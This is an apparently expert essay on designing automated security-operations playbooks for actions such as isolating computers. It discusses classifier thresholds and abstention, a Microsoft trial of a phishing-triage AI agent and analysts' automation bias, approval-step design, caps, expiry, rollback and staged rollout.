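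Microsoft decides whether an isolation was correct by combining machine-learning outputs, comparisons across its products, and expert classification of incidents. The expert classification is valuable, but the other two sources may repeat the original mistake, as an enrichment check can. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of isolations, including ones no customer complained about, without seeing Microsoft's verdict.

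Microsoft sensibly runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, limits how long an automatic isolation lasts, and lets customers end it sooner. It also describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. About 102 of those seconds passed before the decision to isolate it. Microsoft chose to publish this one success, so it is evidence of speed but not of precision. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the system did not act on.

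### Letting the model abstain

A model abstains when it gives no verdict and passes the alert to a person. The simplest way to arrange this is to set two thresholds, as with the workstation. The playbook acts on alerts that score above the upper threshold, closes those below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person.

This works only if the model's mistakes get scores in the middle, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that gives every alert the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which alerts to review. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration on a set of images but not the choice of which predictions to accept. The correction changes the scores without changing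 their order, so a confident mistake still ranks at the top.

Herzog and colleagues found many such mistakes. The 400 apps each classifier was least certain about in a month, about 12% of arrivals, contained on average no more than 31% of its errors. When the researchers withheld uncertain apps using a threshold set from earlier months, F1 on the remaining apps fell for nine of the 16 confidence measures. The classifier with the best overall F1 was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of predictions, but on 5.5% of its most confident 10%. A SOC that kept raising such a classifier's threshold to be safe would eventually have made its playbook less accurate.

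Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set when a system should abstain. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) uses it to identify the attack technique behind an alert. The system measures how poorly the correct technique fits each of 200 labelled alerts, then sets a cut-off that includes the correct technique about 95% of the time. For a new alert, it keeps every technique within the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the system accepts it; otherwise, an analyst decides.

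If new alerts come from the same mix as the examples, the system gives a wrong automatic answer on at most about 5% of alerts. This percentage is a share of all alerts, including those the system doesn't answer. A system that answers only 5% of alerts and gets every one wrong would therefore meet the limit, as would one that never answers. Li saw a system that never answered in one training run, though 20 retrainings didn't reproduce it.

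Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the system must handle. If the system handles at least half of the alerts and gives wrong answers on no more than 5% of all alerts, at most 10% of its automatic answers are wrong. Sixteen of 18 combinations of language model and dataset met both conditions. But the guarantee covers only alerts that are real attacks, so it doesn't limit actions against benign events, which are the main worry for a playbook that isolates computers.

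Abstention can also send analysts more alerts than they can handle. When Li moved thresholds from one dataset to another, wrong answers stayed below 5% in all eight tests, but in one test the system passed 95.7% of alerts to an analyst. Chudasama and colleagues built a system that abstained on 42 of 43 memory snapshots. When they switched off every rule that made it abstain for uncertainty, it still sent 41 to an analyst. Its combined scores hardly distinguished one snapshot from another, so no choice of threshold would have fixed the problem.

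A SOC should therefore set limits on both wrong actions and the number of alerts passed to people. If a model can't meet both limits, it isn't good enough for that action, and the SOC can look for a milder action. It can do the same when nobody is available to review an alert, as with the accountant's login at 02:10 on Saturday.

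## Designing an approval step that catches errors

When an alert is too uncertain for a playbook to act on, an analyst allows or refuses the action. The approval step helps only if the analyst refuses wrong actions more often than right ones. A trial at Microsoft gives rough values for the rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals used in the previous section's formulas.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

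*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The 52 in the Control group worked without the agent. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The 59 in the Blind group got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

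Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or benign. The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. To make a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached a reason that would suit a genuine email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the reason the agent had given for a real Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue held one planted false negative and one planted false positive. The Aware group also learned beforehand that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct, which matched their queue.

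In the figures below, the Control group judged the same kinds of email without a verdict on the screen. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack, agent correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Benign, agent correct | Benign | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Benign, agent wrongly says malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
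| Attack, agent wrongly says benign | Benign | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The agent's false benign verdicts increased analysts' errors the most. Analysts who saw one missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. The two groups' error rates differed little when the agent wrongly called an email malicious, but only because the unaided analysts also judged about half of those harmless emails malicious.

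The agent also brought large gains. Bono calculates that analysts who read only the emails the agent labels malicious find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. With a less accurate agent and more attacks in the queue, the figure is 3.1. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from leaving the agent's benign verdicts unread, which is a form of automatic closure. F1 rises by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, F1 rises to 0.77.

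No group worked this way. The calculation combines the Aware group's answers on the agent's malicious verdicts with the agent's own verdicts on everything else. The 0.93 also overstates how well this arrangement would work, because it is based on an agent that made no mistakes on these emails. Analysts who review only that agent's malicious verdicts see no harmless emails they could mistake for malicious ones, so their precision is automatically 100%.

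The paper's timing table can't be right as printed. It gives the Aware group 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 per benign email and 50.5 per email overall, but the overall average must fall between the other two. The units are probably minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 benign ones at 1.8 come to 50 minutes, so the 50.5 looks like the time for the whole queue. The same calculation for the Control group gives 57.5, close to the printed 56.9. If this reading is correct, analysts spent about two minutes on each email.

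### Whether the analysts rubber-stamped

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, because they approved false ones hardly more often than the Control group and spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This is true in the literal sense of approving everything, since the analysts rejected 46% of the planted false positives.

The evidence that the agent had no influence is much weaker. Each analyst saw only one planted false positive, drawn from a pool of five, so the comparison is between just 56 answers and 52. A rough 95% range for the difference is from 13 points lower to 25 points higher, and the upper end is nearly as large as the 29-point effect of the false benign verdicts. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because the Aware group got the suspected attacks first, while still learning the task, whereas the Control group got its attacks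 in random order. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group and would have made a fairer comparison, but it isn't in the timing table.

Designers of an approval step benefit more from knowing how much an approval raises the odds that an action is right. Suppose a playbook requests approval for 100 actions, 80 of them right. At the trial's rates, analysts approve 88% of the right actions (about 70) and 54% of the wrong ones (about 11). Precision rises from 80% to about 87%, but the analysts block ten right actions along with nine wrong ones. In the earlier enrichment example, an independent check multiplied the odds that an alert was malicious by 90. An analyst's approval multiplies them by about 1.6 (0.88/0.54).

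That may be too pessimistic. The five planted false positives seem to have been unusually deceptive, since the Control group judged 48% of them malicious but only 35% of the other benign emails. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a computer may also have better evidence than an email and a few screenshots.

The pay gave analysts an incentive to agree with the agent. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a benign email, and their pay depended on both points and speed. Someone who accepted every verdict without opening any emails would have scored 35 out of 40. The published rates imply that the Aware group, who did open them, averaged about 33. A SOC that judges its staff by the number of tickets they close creates the same incentive.

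Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and chose to exclude 13 responses that scored below 40%. Bono does report the unfavourable 46%, and argues from it that people add little by reading the agent's benign verdicts. But the Control group caught 83% of the same attacks, so one could equally argue for hiding the verdict.

### Automation bias in other fields

The false benign verdicts are an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated judgement and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice (such as approving a wrong isolation), from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag.

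Researchers disagree about how common the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for SOCs, but Microsoft's trial also used professionals on a familiar task and found a large effect.

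Wrong AI advice can also mislead medical experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been right. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The 7% isn't comparable with Microsoft's 46%, because it counts only cases in which the same person had first been right.

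The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An approval form that requires a written reason for refusing but not for approving therefore makes analysts more likely to approve.

Training might help approvers catch errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Their odds of doing so were about 60% lower after adjustment for factors such as age and performance in practice rounds. It is unclear whether military training produced this difference or the academy attracts people who are harder to sway.

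### Right answers and wrong reasons

Analysts can judge an alert correctly without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European SOC six cases built from alerts that had occurred there some weeks earlier. Using their usual tools and no AI, the analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and to explain the decision in writing. Of 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were right, but only 22 (31%) were both right and accurately explained.

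The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because four of the six cases were false alarms, so dismissing all six would have scored 67%. The figure is also inexact, since the paper lists one of those four cases as a false positive in a table but as a true alarm in a footnote.

One case studied by Moosmann and colleagues involved developers' traffic that a firewall rule expressly allowed. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one of them could explain why. Participants often complained of missing information, though nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, so a SOC can't choose its approvers by seniority alone. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have known the reason and written it badly. But analysts who judge by what looks normal will probably do worst when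 a model makes a new kind of mistake, which is when an approval step matters most.

Showing the model's reasons may not help an approver catch its errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A fluent paragraph about why an email is benign, like those that accompanied Microsoft's planted errors, doesn't make checking easier.

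*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged four simulated alerts in each style. One style, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have changed the AI's recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
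|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two styles could easily be chance. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that any style is better than no explanation. Its accuracy figures also don't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the design advice preliminary. Still, a counterfactual has the practical advantage of giving the analyst a fact to check. For the invoicing add-in, the counterfactual might be that the program would count as benign if the IT department had installed it.

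### Design choices with experimental support

The best-known remedy is to have the analyst judge the alert before seeing the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people rely more on advice they see before forming a view. The evidence comes from other kinds of AI-assisted decisions, so the effect of judging first in a SOC is uncertain.

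In an approval step, the analyst would review the evidence without the model's score, record a verdict, and only then see the model's verdict. If the two disagreed, the case would go to a colleague. But a playbook requests approval only when it is about to act, so the analyst can infer the model's verdict from the request. A SOC can hide the verdict by mixing in alerts that the model judged benign, but reviewing them takes analysts time.

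Hiding the verdict also can't prevent the errors analysts make without the model's influence. The Control group never saw a verdict and still judged 48% of the planted false positives malicious. To do better, analysts need better evidence or a better way to examine it.

There is some evidence that structured checks help analysts recognise alerts that need escalation. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) developed a process of 13 checks for junior analysts, such as how often the same alert has fired before, what other alerts surround it, and whether the targeted machine changed its behaviour afterwards. Ten analysts at a commercial SOC judged 80 alerts each, five of them using the process. On alerts that deserved escalation, analysts using the process were right in 39 of 44 judgements, compared with 29 of 44 for those without it. On the other alerts, both groups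 were right about 95% of the time.

The analysts' notes suggest why. One analyst who wasn't using the process dismissed an alert about an infected machine contacting its controller because the connection had fewer than 50 packets, a cut-off meant for a different attack. Another, who was using the process, expected an alert to be a false alarm because that type usually was, but reconsidered after finding related alerts from the same address.

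Kersten and colleagues gave the process to the first five recruits but not the next five, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The first five also had extra training. The experiment didn't involve an AI verdict or measure how long the checks took. A short checklist is still likely to help in an approval step, because it makes the analyst look at more than the score.

### Design choices that are only plausible

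The studies above didn't test the next four design choices, so the case for them rests on reasoning and the incidents described earlier.

An approval request should include evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the IT department's installation record for the add-in, for the same reason that an enrichment check should be independent. Several checks in the structured process don't rely on a model's verdict, which may partly be why it worked.

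The request should also state what the action will affect. An analyst who sees only "Isolate host WS-0412?" has little to judge by. Most analysts would stop if the request read "Isolate WS-0412, the dispatch computer in the Leeds warehouse, used by four people; 2,999 similar requests in the last five minutes". At Cloudflare, a warning that the command would disable R2 for every customer might have prevented the outage. KnowBe4's software dropped part of a search after the administrator had entered it. To guard against this kind of error, the playbook should work out the exact list of targets before requesting approval, show that list, and act on nothing outside it.

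For the most serious actions, a SOC can require a second approver. Suppose two analysts each approve 54% of wrong actions and 88% of right ones, as in Microsoft's trial. If their judgements are independent, requiring both to approve lets through only 29% of the wrong actions, but it also blocks 23% of the right ones and doubles the staff time per request. If both make the same mistakes because they read the same misleading screen, the second approver catches no extra errors. A better second approver is someone with different knowledge, such as the owner of the affected server, who decides without seeing the first analyst's answer.

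A SOC can measure its own error rates with planted test cases, as the trial did. The playbook occasionally sends analysts a prepared request that has a known right answer and triggers no real action. The cases have to include justified actions as well as wrong ones, or analysts will learn to refuse whatever looks odd. A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate. If analysts wrongly approve 10 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 100 cases, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%, which is enough to notice a serious problem but not a small improvement. Analysts should know about the tests, but punishing individuals for their results would give them a reason to refuse everything doubtful.

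### How many requests a team can answer

Every one of these measures takes time. The number of analysts that an approval step keeps busy is

$$\text{analysts} = \frac{\text{requests per hour} \times \text{minutes per request}}{60}$$

The number of minutes to allow for each review is harder to choose. Microsoft's analysts probably took about two minutes per email. Moosmann and colleagues allowed about five per case, and most of their participants said that wasn't enough. Kersten and colleagues estimated ten.

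The improved classifier from the previous section flags about 110 events a day. At ten minutes each, approving every isolation would take about 18 hours of work a day, more than two full shifts. A team that can't spare those hours should raise the threshold for requesting approval or choose a milder action that doesn't need it.

A team also can't plan to run at full capacity, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If one analyst does nothing but answer requests, which arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision:

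$$\text{time to decision} = \frac{m}{1-u}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of minutes per request and $u$ is the share of the analyst's time spent on requests. At ten minutes each, three requests an hour fill half the analyst's time, and the average decision comes after 20 minutes. At five an hour it comes after 60 minutes, and at five and a half after two hours. To keep the average decision within the 29-minute average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, the analyst can take slightly fewer than four requests an hour, although working without a break they could handle six.

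When more requests arrive than the team can handle, either the queue grows or people spend less time on each request. Shorter reviews are easy to miss because the queue doesn't grow. If one analyst answers 20 requests in an hour, the average review can't have lasted more than three minutes, even if the procedure requires longer. A SOC can check review times by comparing when each request was opened and answered in the playbook's log.

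Grouping identical requests, such as those for the invoicing add-in, saves a lot of time. But one careless click can then isolate every machine in the company, so a grouped request should get a slower review and perhaps the second approver. Attackers can also flood the queue with a few hundred harmless alerts before the real attack. Grouping helps here too, unless the attacker can make every alert look different.

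### When nobody answers

If the approver doesn't respond, the playbook can act, hold, or apply a milder temporary measure while it continues to request approval for the harsher one. Someone has to choose among these options in advance.

The previous section's server shows how the three compare. A wrong isolation costs 20,000, and a real attack costs an extra 50,000 if it continues over an unattended weekend. Suppose that blocking the server's outgoing internet traffic costs 2,000 if the alert is false and prevents 80% of the loss if it is real. (These two figures are also invented.) The expected losses are:

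| Probability of an attack | Act: isolate | Hold: do nothing | Milder: block outgoing traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 19,600 | 1,000 | 2,160 |
| 30% | 14,000 | 15,000 | 4,400 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 45,000 | 9,200 |

Holding is cheapest below about 5%, isolating is cheapest above about 64%, and the milder measure is cheapest in between. The width of that middle range depends on how well the milder measure works. If it prevents only 20% of the loss, it is cheapest only between about 17% and 31%. A SOC should therefore test its milder measure against a realistic attack before making it the default.

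A temporary block should last until a person reviews the alert. If it ends after an hour and nobody has looked, the attacker can resume at 03:10. While the block is in place, the playbook should try to reach the next person on the on-call list. For a patient monitor, the playbook must by default hold off on blocking and telephone the ward.

The default also determines the effect of ignoring a request, which amounts to approval if the playbook acts without an answer and refusal if it holds. The log should record "no answer" as a separate outcome, because a SOC that counts lapsed requests as refusals will overestimate how sceptical its analysts are.

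## Limiting, testing and undoing automatic actions

Even with a sensible threshold and a careful approver, a playbook will sometimes isolate the wrong machine. A SOC can limit the damage in advance without knowing which verdicts will be wrong.

### What the playbook may touch

The first limit on a playbook is the permissions of its own account. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, isolating a machine in Defender requires both a role that allows remediation and access to the machine's group. If the playbook's account has access only to a group of office workstations, a command to isolate a domain controller fails, even if a faulty condition triggers it.

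Attackers can also misuse broad permissions. The SANS Institute describes an attack on 11 March 2026 that wiped devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. The attackers reportedly used Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing an organisation's computers and phones. CISA then urged organisations to harden such tools, starting with tighter permissions. A playbook account that can isolate every machine in a company deserves the same care.

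The playbook should also have a list of machines and accounts that it must leave to a person, including the analysts' own workstations and the emergency administrator accounts that a company keeps in reserve for when the usual ones stop working. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how to exempt users, device groups and network addresses, but advises against it because exempt assets get less protection. Exempting a device group also turns off automated investigation for it.

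Microsoft has a point, since an attacker who takes over an exempt account can keep using it until a person steps in. The list of exempt accounts should therefore be short, with a named owner and a review date for every entry. Emergency accounts are still worth exempting, as long as any login to one immediately alerts whoever is on duty. Almost nobody should be using these accounts, so the alerts will seldom be a nuisance.

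### Caps and stops

A cap on how many machines can be isolated in an hour has to cover all playbooks together, because three playbooks with separate caps of 20 can isolate 60 machines. The cap also has to work when many copies of one playbook run at once. If 3,000 alerts start 3,000 copies within five minutes, dozens of them may read the counter at 19, one below the cap, and each will then isolate a machine. To prevent this, each copy must check the counter and add to it in a single step, before another copy reads it.

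A reasonable starting cap is the number of justified isolations in the busiest hour of the past year, as long as staff could quickly undo that many mistakes. Six analysts could release 20 machines in about 17 minutes if each machine took five minutes. Microsoft claims in *defender news* that it disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month and protects 580,000 devices from encryption, or between eight and nine devices per attack. That average would fit under a cap of 20, but it doesn't show how many devices would be involved in the rare attack on a whole company, and Defender doesn't necessarily isolate every device it protects.

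Twenty isolations could also take every computer in one warehouse offline. A SOC can add smaller caps for particular sites or jobs, such as isolating no more than one dispatch computer at a time.

A stop halts the playbook when many similar verdicts arrive together. For instance, it might let the playbook isolate the first ten machines with the same suspicious file, then hold further isolations until a person decides. It should count alerts from different machines rather than completed isolations, which may lag behind. Counting by file alone isn't enough, because a bad model update can flag a different program on every machine. The playbook can also count verdicts by detection rule and by model version, and the cap still limits bursts of verdicts that have no file, rule or model version in common.

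### Expiry and rollback

An expiry time ends an action automatically after a set period, which caps the hours until reversal in the harm formula even if everyone forgets about the isolated machine. If all 3,000 wrong isolations had expired after four hours, the loss would have been at most 12,000 working hours instead of 65,500.

Expiry also releases machines that really are infected, so the temporary block in the previous section lasted until a person had reviewed the alert. For a workstation, one compromise is for the playbook to switch from full to selective isolation when the time limit expires, allowing chosen programs or services to connect, and to contact the next person on call. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a similar option in which customers set how long the period lasts and, if they require approval, the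 product notifies an administrator when it ends.

Before acting, the playbook should record the machine's current state and give the action a number. Suppose an analyst isolated a laptop on Monday over a stolen password, and the playbook wrongly flags the same laptop on Tuesday because of the add-in. Releasing the laptop to undo Tuesday's mistake would also undo Monday's correct decision. KnowBe4's staff faced the same problem when they had to separate legitimate messages from real phishing before restoring anything.

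Rollback then restores the recorded state. Microsoft's instructions contain several reasons to test this on real machines:

- On networks that route web traffic through a proxy server, an isolated machine may be unable to recover. Microsoft recommends selective isolation there.
- A machine that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network can't reach Defender's cloud service once it is isolated.
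- If a machine is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. A laptop could therefore lose its connection on Thursday because of a verdict that the SOC withdrew on Tuesday, unless someone also cancelled the waiting command.
- On Linux, changing a firewall rule can lift the isolation by accident.

Microsoft offers a script that forces the release of unresponsive Windows machines. Each copy works on only one machine and expires after three days. Someone still has to get the script onto a machine with no network connection, so the process is closer to the technician's 30-minute visit than to a five-minute release.

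Other automation can also undo an action that should have stayed in place. Microsoft warns that a script that regularly re-enables all current employees' accounts could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled.

### A host-isolation playbook

The following pseudocode combines these controls. The numbers are starting points for the company with 3,000 workstations.

```
SETTINGS
  mode          OFF, SHADOW or LIVE
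  hourly cap    20 isolations, all playbooks together
  burst limit   10 machines with the same evidence in 10 minutes
  expiry        4 hours

WHEN AN ALERT ARRIVES
  if mode is OFF, or the score is below the threshold:
      send the alert to an analyst; stop
  if the machine has no "office workstation" tag,
  or the machine or its user is on the protected list:
      ask for approval; stop
  if an analyst has already rejected this exact evidence:
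      log the alert; stop
  if a hold on this evidence is in force,
  or this machine takes the count above the burst limit:
      hold all further isolations for this evidence
      send the on-call analyst one grouped request; stop
  try to take one place under the hourly cap
  if no place is free:
      page the on-call analyst; ask for approval; stop
  if mode is SHADOW:
      log "would isolate"; send the alert to an analyst; stop

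  give the action a number; save the machine's present state
  isolate the machine; start the expiry timer
  tell the user and the SOC what happened and why
  if the machine does not confirm within 2 minutes:
      alert an analyst

WHEN THE TIMER ENDS
  if an analyst has confirmed the attack: keep the isolation
  otherwise: change to selective isolation; page the next person

WHEN AN ANALYST REJECTS THE VERDICT
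  add the exact evidence to the rejected list for 7 days
  for every action that rests on this evidence:
      cancel any waiting isolation command
      restore the saved state, unless someone has changed it since
      test the connection; if it fails, send a technician
```

Without the rejected list, the vendor's faulty model would flag the add-in again as soon as an analyst released a workstation, and the playbook would isolate the workstation again. But the list is also a small suppression rule, so each entry should match one exact file and expire after a few days. The list also has to include the verdicts about the add-in before the rollback starts, or the playbook could isolate the first released machines again.

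The expiry timer should run on the machine itself if the product allows it. Otherwise, if the SOAR platform fails, every isolated machine could stay cut off with no command to release it.

### The 3,000 workstations with a cap

Suppose the vendor's faulty update arrives again at 09:00, and the playbook has a cap of 20 isolations an hour but no burst limit. At about ten alerts a second, the playbook reaches the cap in two seconds. The other 2,980 employees keep working. If the team takes an hour to notice the mistake and then releases the 20 machines by hand, the company loses about 23 working hours.

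If the add-in really is malware, the same cap leaves it running on 2,980 machines until somebody lifts the cap. The table compares the false alarm with the real attack, counting infected machine-hours from 09:00 until isolation. In the capped rows, an analyst responds and starts releasing the machines if the alarm is false. In a real attack, the analyst lifts the cap, and the playbook takes another five minutes to isolate the rest.

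| Control | If the verdict is wrong: working hours lost | If the verdict is right: infected machine-hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| No cap | 65,500 | 125 |
| Cap, answer after 10 minutes | 6 | 620 |
| Cap, answer after 1 hour | 23 | 3,100 |

The two columns can't be compared hour for hour, because an infected machine-hour can be far worse than a lost working hour, and an hour may be long enough for ransomware to encrypt most of the company. With the invented costs from the threshold calculations, a wrong isolation in a mass error costs 1,090 and a delay in a real attack costs 5,000 per machine. Holding back the other 2,980 isolations is worthwhile if the chance that the burst is a real attack is below about 18%. If a faster answer cuts the cost of delay to 1,000, that threshold rises to about 52%.

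The IT department's installation records can help tell a false alarm from a real attack. A SOC could set a higher burst limit for programs with no such record, like one that appeared ten minutes ago and is moving from machine to machine, because waiting does the most harm in these cases.

The cap works least well when nobody is there to respond. If it reopens every hour from 18:00 on Friday until 08:00 on Monday, the playbook isolates 1,240 machines. That is a very large mistake if the alarm is false, and if the attack is real, the malware is still running on 1,760 machines on Monday morning. The burst limit keeps the playbook stopped after ten machines, which fixes the problem for false alarms but makes the delay worse in a real attack. Like an approval step, a low limit therefore needs someone to respond at night, or a milder automatic block on the remaining machines.

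Better prevention reduces the risk of setting a low cap. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that self-spreading attacks were common long before today's AI products, and argues that defences without AI can prevent even very fast attacks. For example, if workstations can't connect directly to one another, an infected machine has fewer ways to reach the others while the playbook waits.

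### Microsoft's automatic isolation

In May 2026, Microsoft added a preview of automatic workstation isolation to attack disruption, with several of the controls above. Defender isolates only machines involved in the incident. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a defined window, and that staff can release a machine earlier. Microsoft says the automatic release is meant to prevent prolonged business impact, but its announcement doesn't give the length of the window, which customers need to know to plan for weekends.

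The restriction to workstations is sensible because Defender has a narrower action for machines that many others depend on. When it contains a domain controller, it blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves the rest running. Microsoft has also introduced Selective Response Actions, which let customers decide during installation how high-impact actions apply to their most important systems. The feature entered preview in May and was generally available by the July news post.

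Automatic isolation was probably still in preview in late November 2026. Microsoft labelled it a preview in June and did not report a general release in its July and August news posts or in its main announcement of Defender features at the Ignite conference in November.

Microsoft's overview doesn't describe an hourly cap that customers can set. Limiting isolation to one incident isn't a substitute, since a bad update could bring thousands of machines into the same incident. Microsoft says its staff respond to anomalous behaviour around the clock, and the 99% precision it claims would, if correct, make a mass error less likely. But both safeguards depend on Microsoft. A customer that wants a firm limit has to choose which device groups the feature may act on, and the settings for that are coarse.

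### When an attacker provokes the response

Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, found that attackers can also trigger automated containment to lock an organisation out of its own systems.

A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because the attacker's activity is real and the verdict may well be correct. The isolation or lockout would even count as a success when measuring precision. Enriquez instead calls for governance controls, safeguards that consider an account's privileges, and limits on the system as a whole.

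Narrow permissions and a protected list matter most here, because they stop the playbook from acting on accounts that staff need for the repair. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, warns in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that attackers can use an unconfigured product to disrupt administrators' accounts and so delay the response. He still considers such features most important for understaffed teams. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but advises customers to keep attack disruption on and to make targeted exclusions. This advice favours exclusions somewhat more than its documentation does.

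With the playbook above, an attacker could trigger at most 20 isolations an hour. Each machine would stay fully isolated for at most four hours unless a person decided otherwise, so at most 80 of the 3,000 machines would be fully isolated at once. This would be a nuisance, but the company could keep working.

An attacker could exploit the cap, though, by using up the 20 places with noisy activity on unimportant machines and then starting the real attack elsewhere. The SOC can reserve a few places for evidence that isn't part of the burst, and the on-call analyst should be paged when the cap is nearly full, before the playbook has to stop.

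It is easy to forget to tell the SOC what an automatic action has done. Enriquez describes an incident in spring 2025 in which a user entered a password on a phishing site and Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. According to CSO Online, the analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they took the lockouts for an attack spreading through the company and called in the security leadership. A plain label on each automatic action, giving the playbook's name and the reason, would probably have prevented the escalation.

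### From past alerts to live use

Testing should begin with a replay, which runs the playbook's logic on past alerts whose outcomes are known. Microsoft's vulnerability shielding similarly simulates a preventive plan against 90 days of real activity before a customer approves it. A SOC can choose its threshold and caps using the first 60 days of alerts and check them on the last 30, so that it doesn't test the settings on the data it used to choose them.

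Replaying past alerts through a playbook is easy, but it can make the playbook look more accurate than it is. Analysts may have closed some of those alerts wrongly, and nobody investigated others at all. The asset inventory has also changed, so a replay with today's asset labels can hide mistakes that the playbook would have made at the time.

In shadow mode, the playbook runs on live alerts and records the actions it would have taken, but doesn't take them. Analysts handle the alerts as usual and see the playbook's decisions only after making their own. Suppose the playbook would have isolated six machines a day across the company, or 180 in a month, and analysts judge 36 of these isolations wrong. The error rate is 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 15% to 26%. That is 1.2 wrong isolations a day, below the company's limit of two.

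The SOC can also use shadow mode to measure how much time automatic action would save. For each real attack, it compares when the playbook would have acted with when an analyst did. If the difference is usually a minute or two, automatic isolation isn't worth the risk.

Shadow mode never isolates a machine, so it can't show whether releasing one works. The next stage tests this on a small group of machines. The group should include laptops on the virtual private network, machines behind the proxy and computers from several departments. Using only the IT department's computers would be convenient but unrepresentative.

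A small group of 50 of the 3,000 machines would have about three isolations in a month, too few to establish the error rate even if all three were correct. The SOC should instead use the group for drills, isolating each machine at an agreed time and measuring how long it takes to get the user working again. It should then extend automatic isolation to more machines in steps, pausing after each.

| Stage | Machines affected | Main measures | Go on when |
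|---|---:|---|---|
| Replay | 0 | Wrong isolations per day, busiest hour, protected machines selected | At most two wrong a day and no protected machine |
| Shadow mode | 0 | Share that analysts judge wrong, minutes gained in real attacks | A month of results within the limit, with a useful gain in time |
| Small group | 50 | Time to release in drills, failed releases | Every release works, the slowest within 30 minutes |
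| Wider release | 300, then 1,000, then 3,000 | Reversal rate, time to reversal, expiries without review | A month within the limits at each step |

The limits in the last column are judgements, and a hospital would want stricter ones. The vendor will keep updating the model after the playbook has reached all 3,000 machines. For the first day after an update, a cautious SOC can allow automatic isolation based on the new version's verdicts only in the small group, and require approval elsewhere. In the add-in case, that would have limited automatic isolation to at most 50 machines, even without a cap. Waiting for approval would slow the response to whatever new attack the update was meant to catch.

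### Measuring reversals

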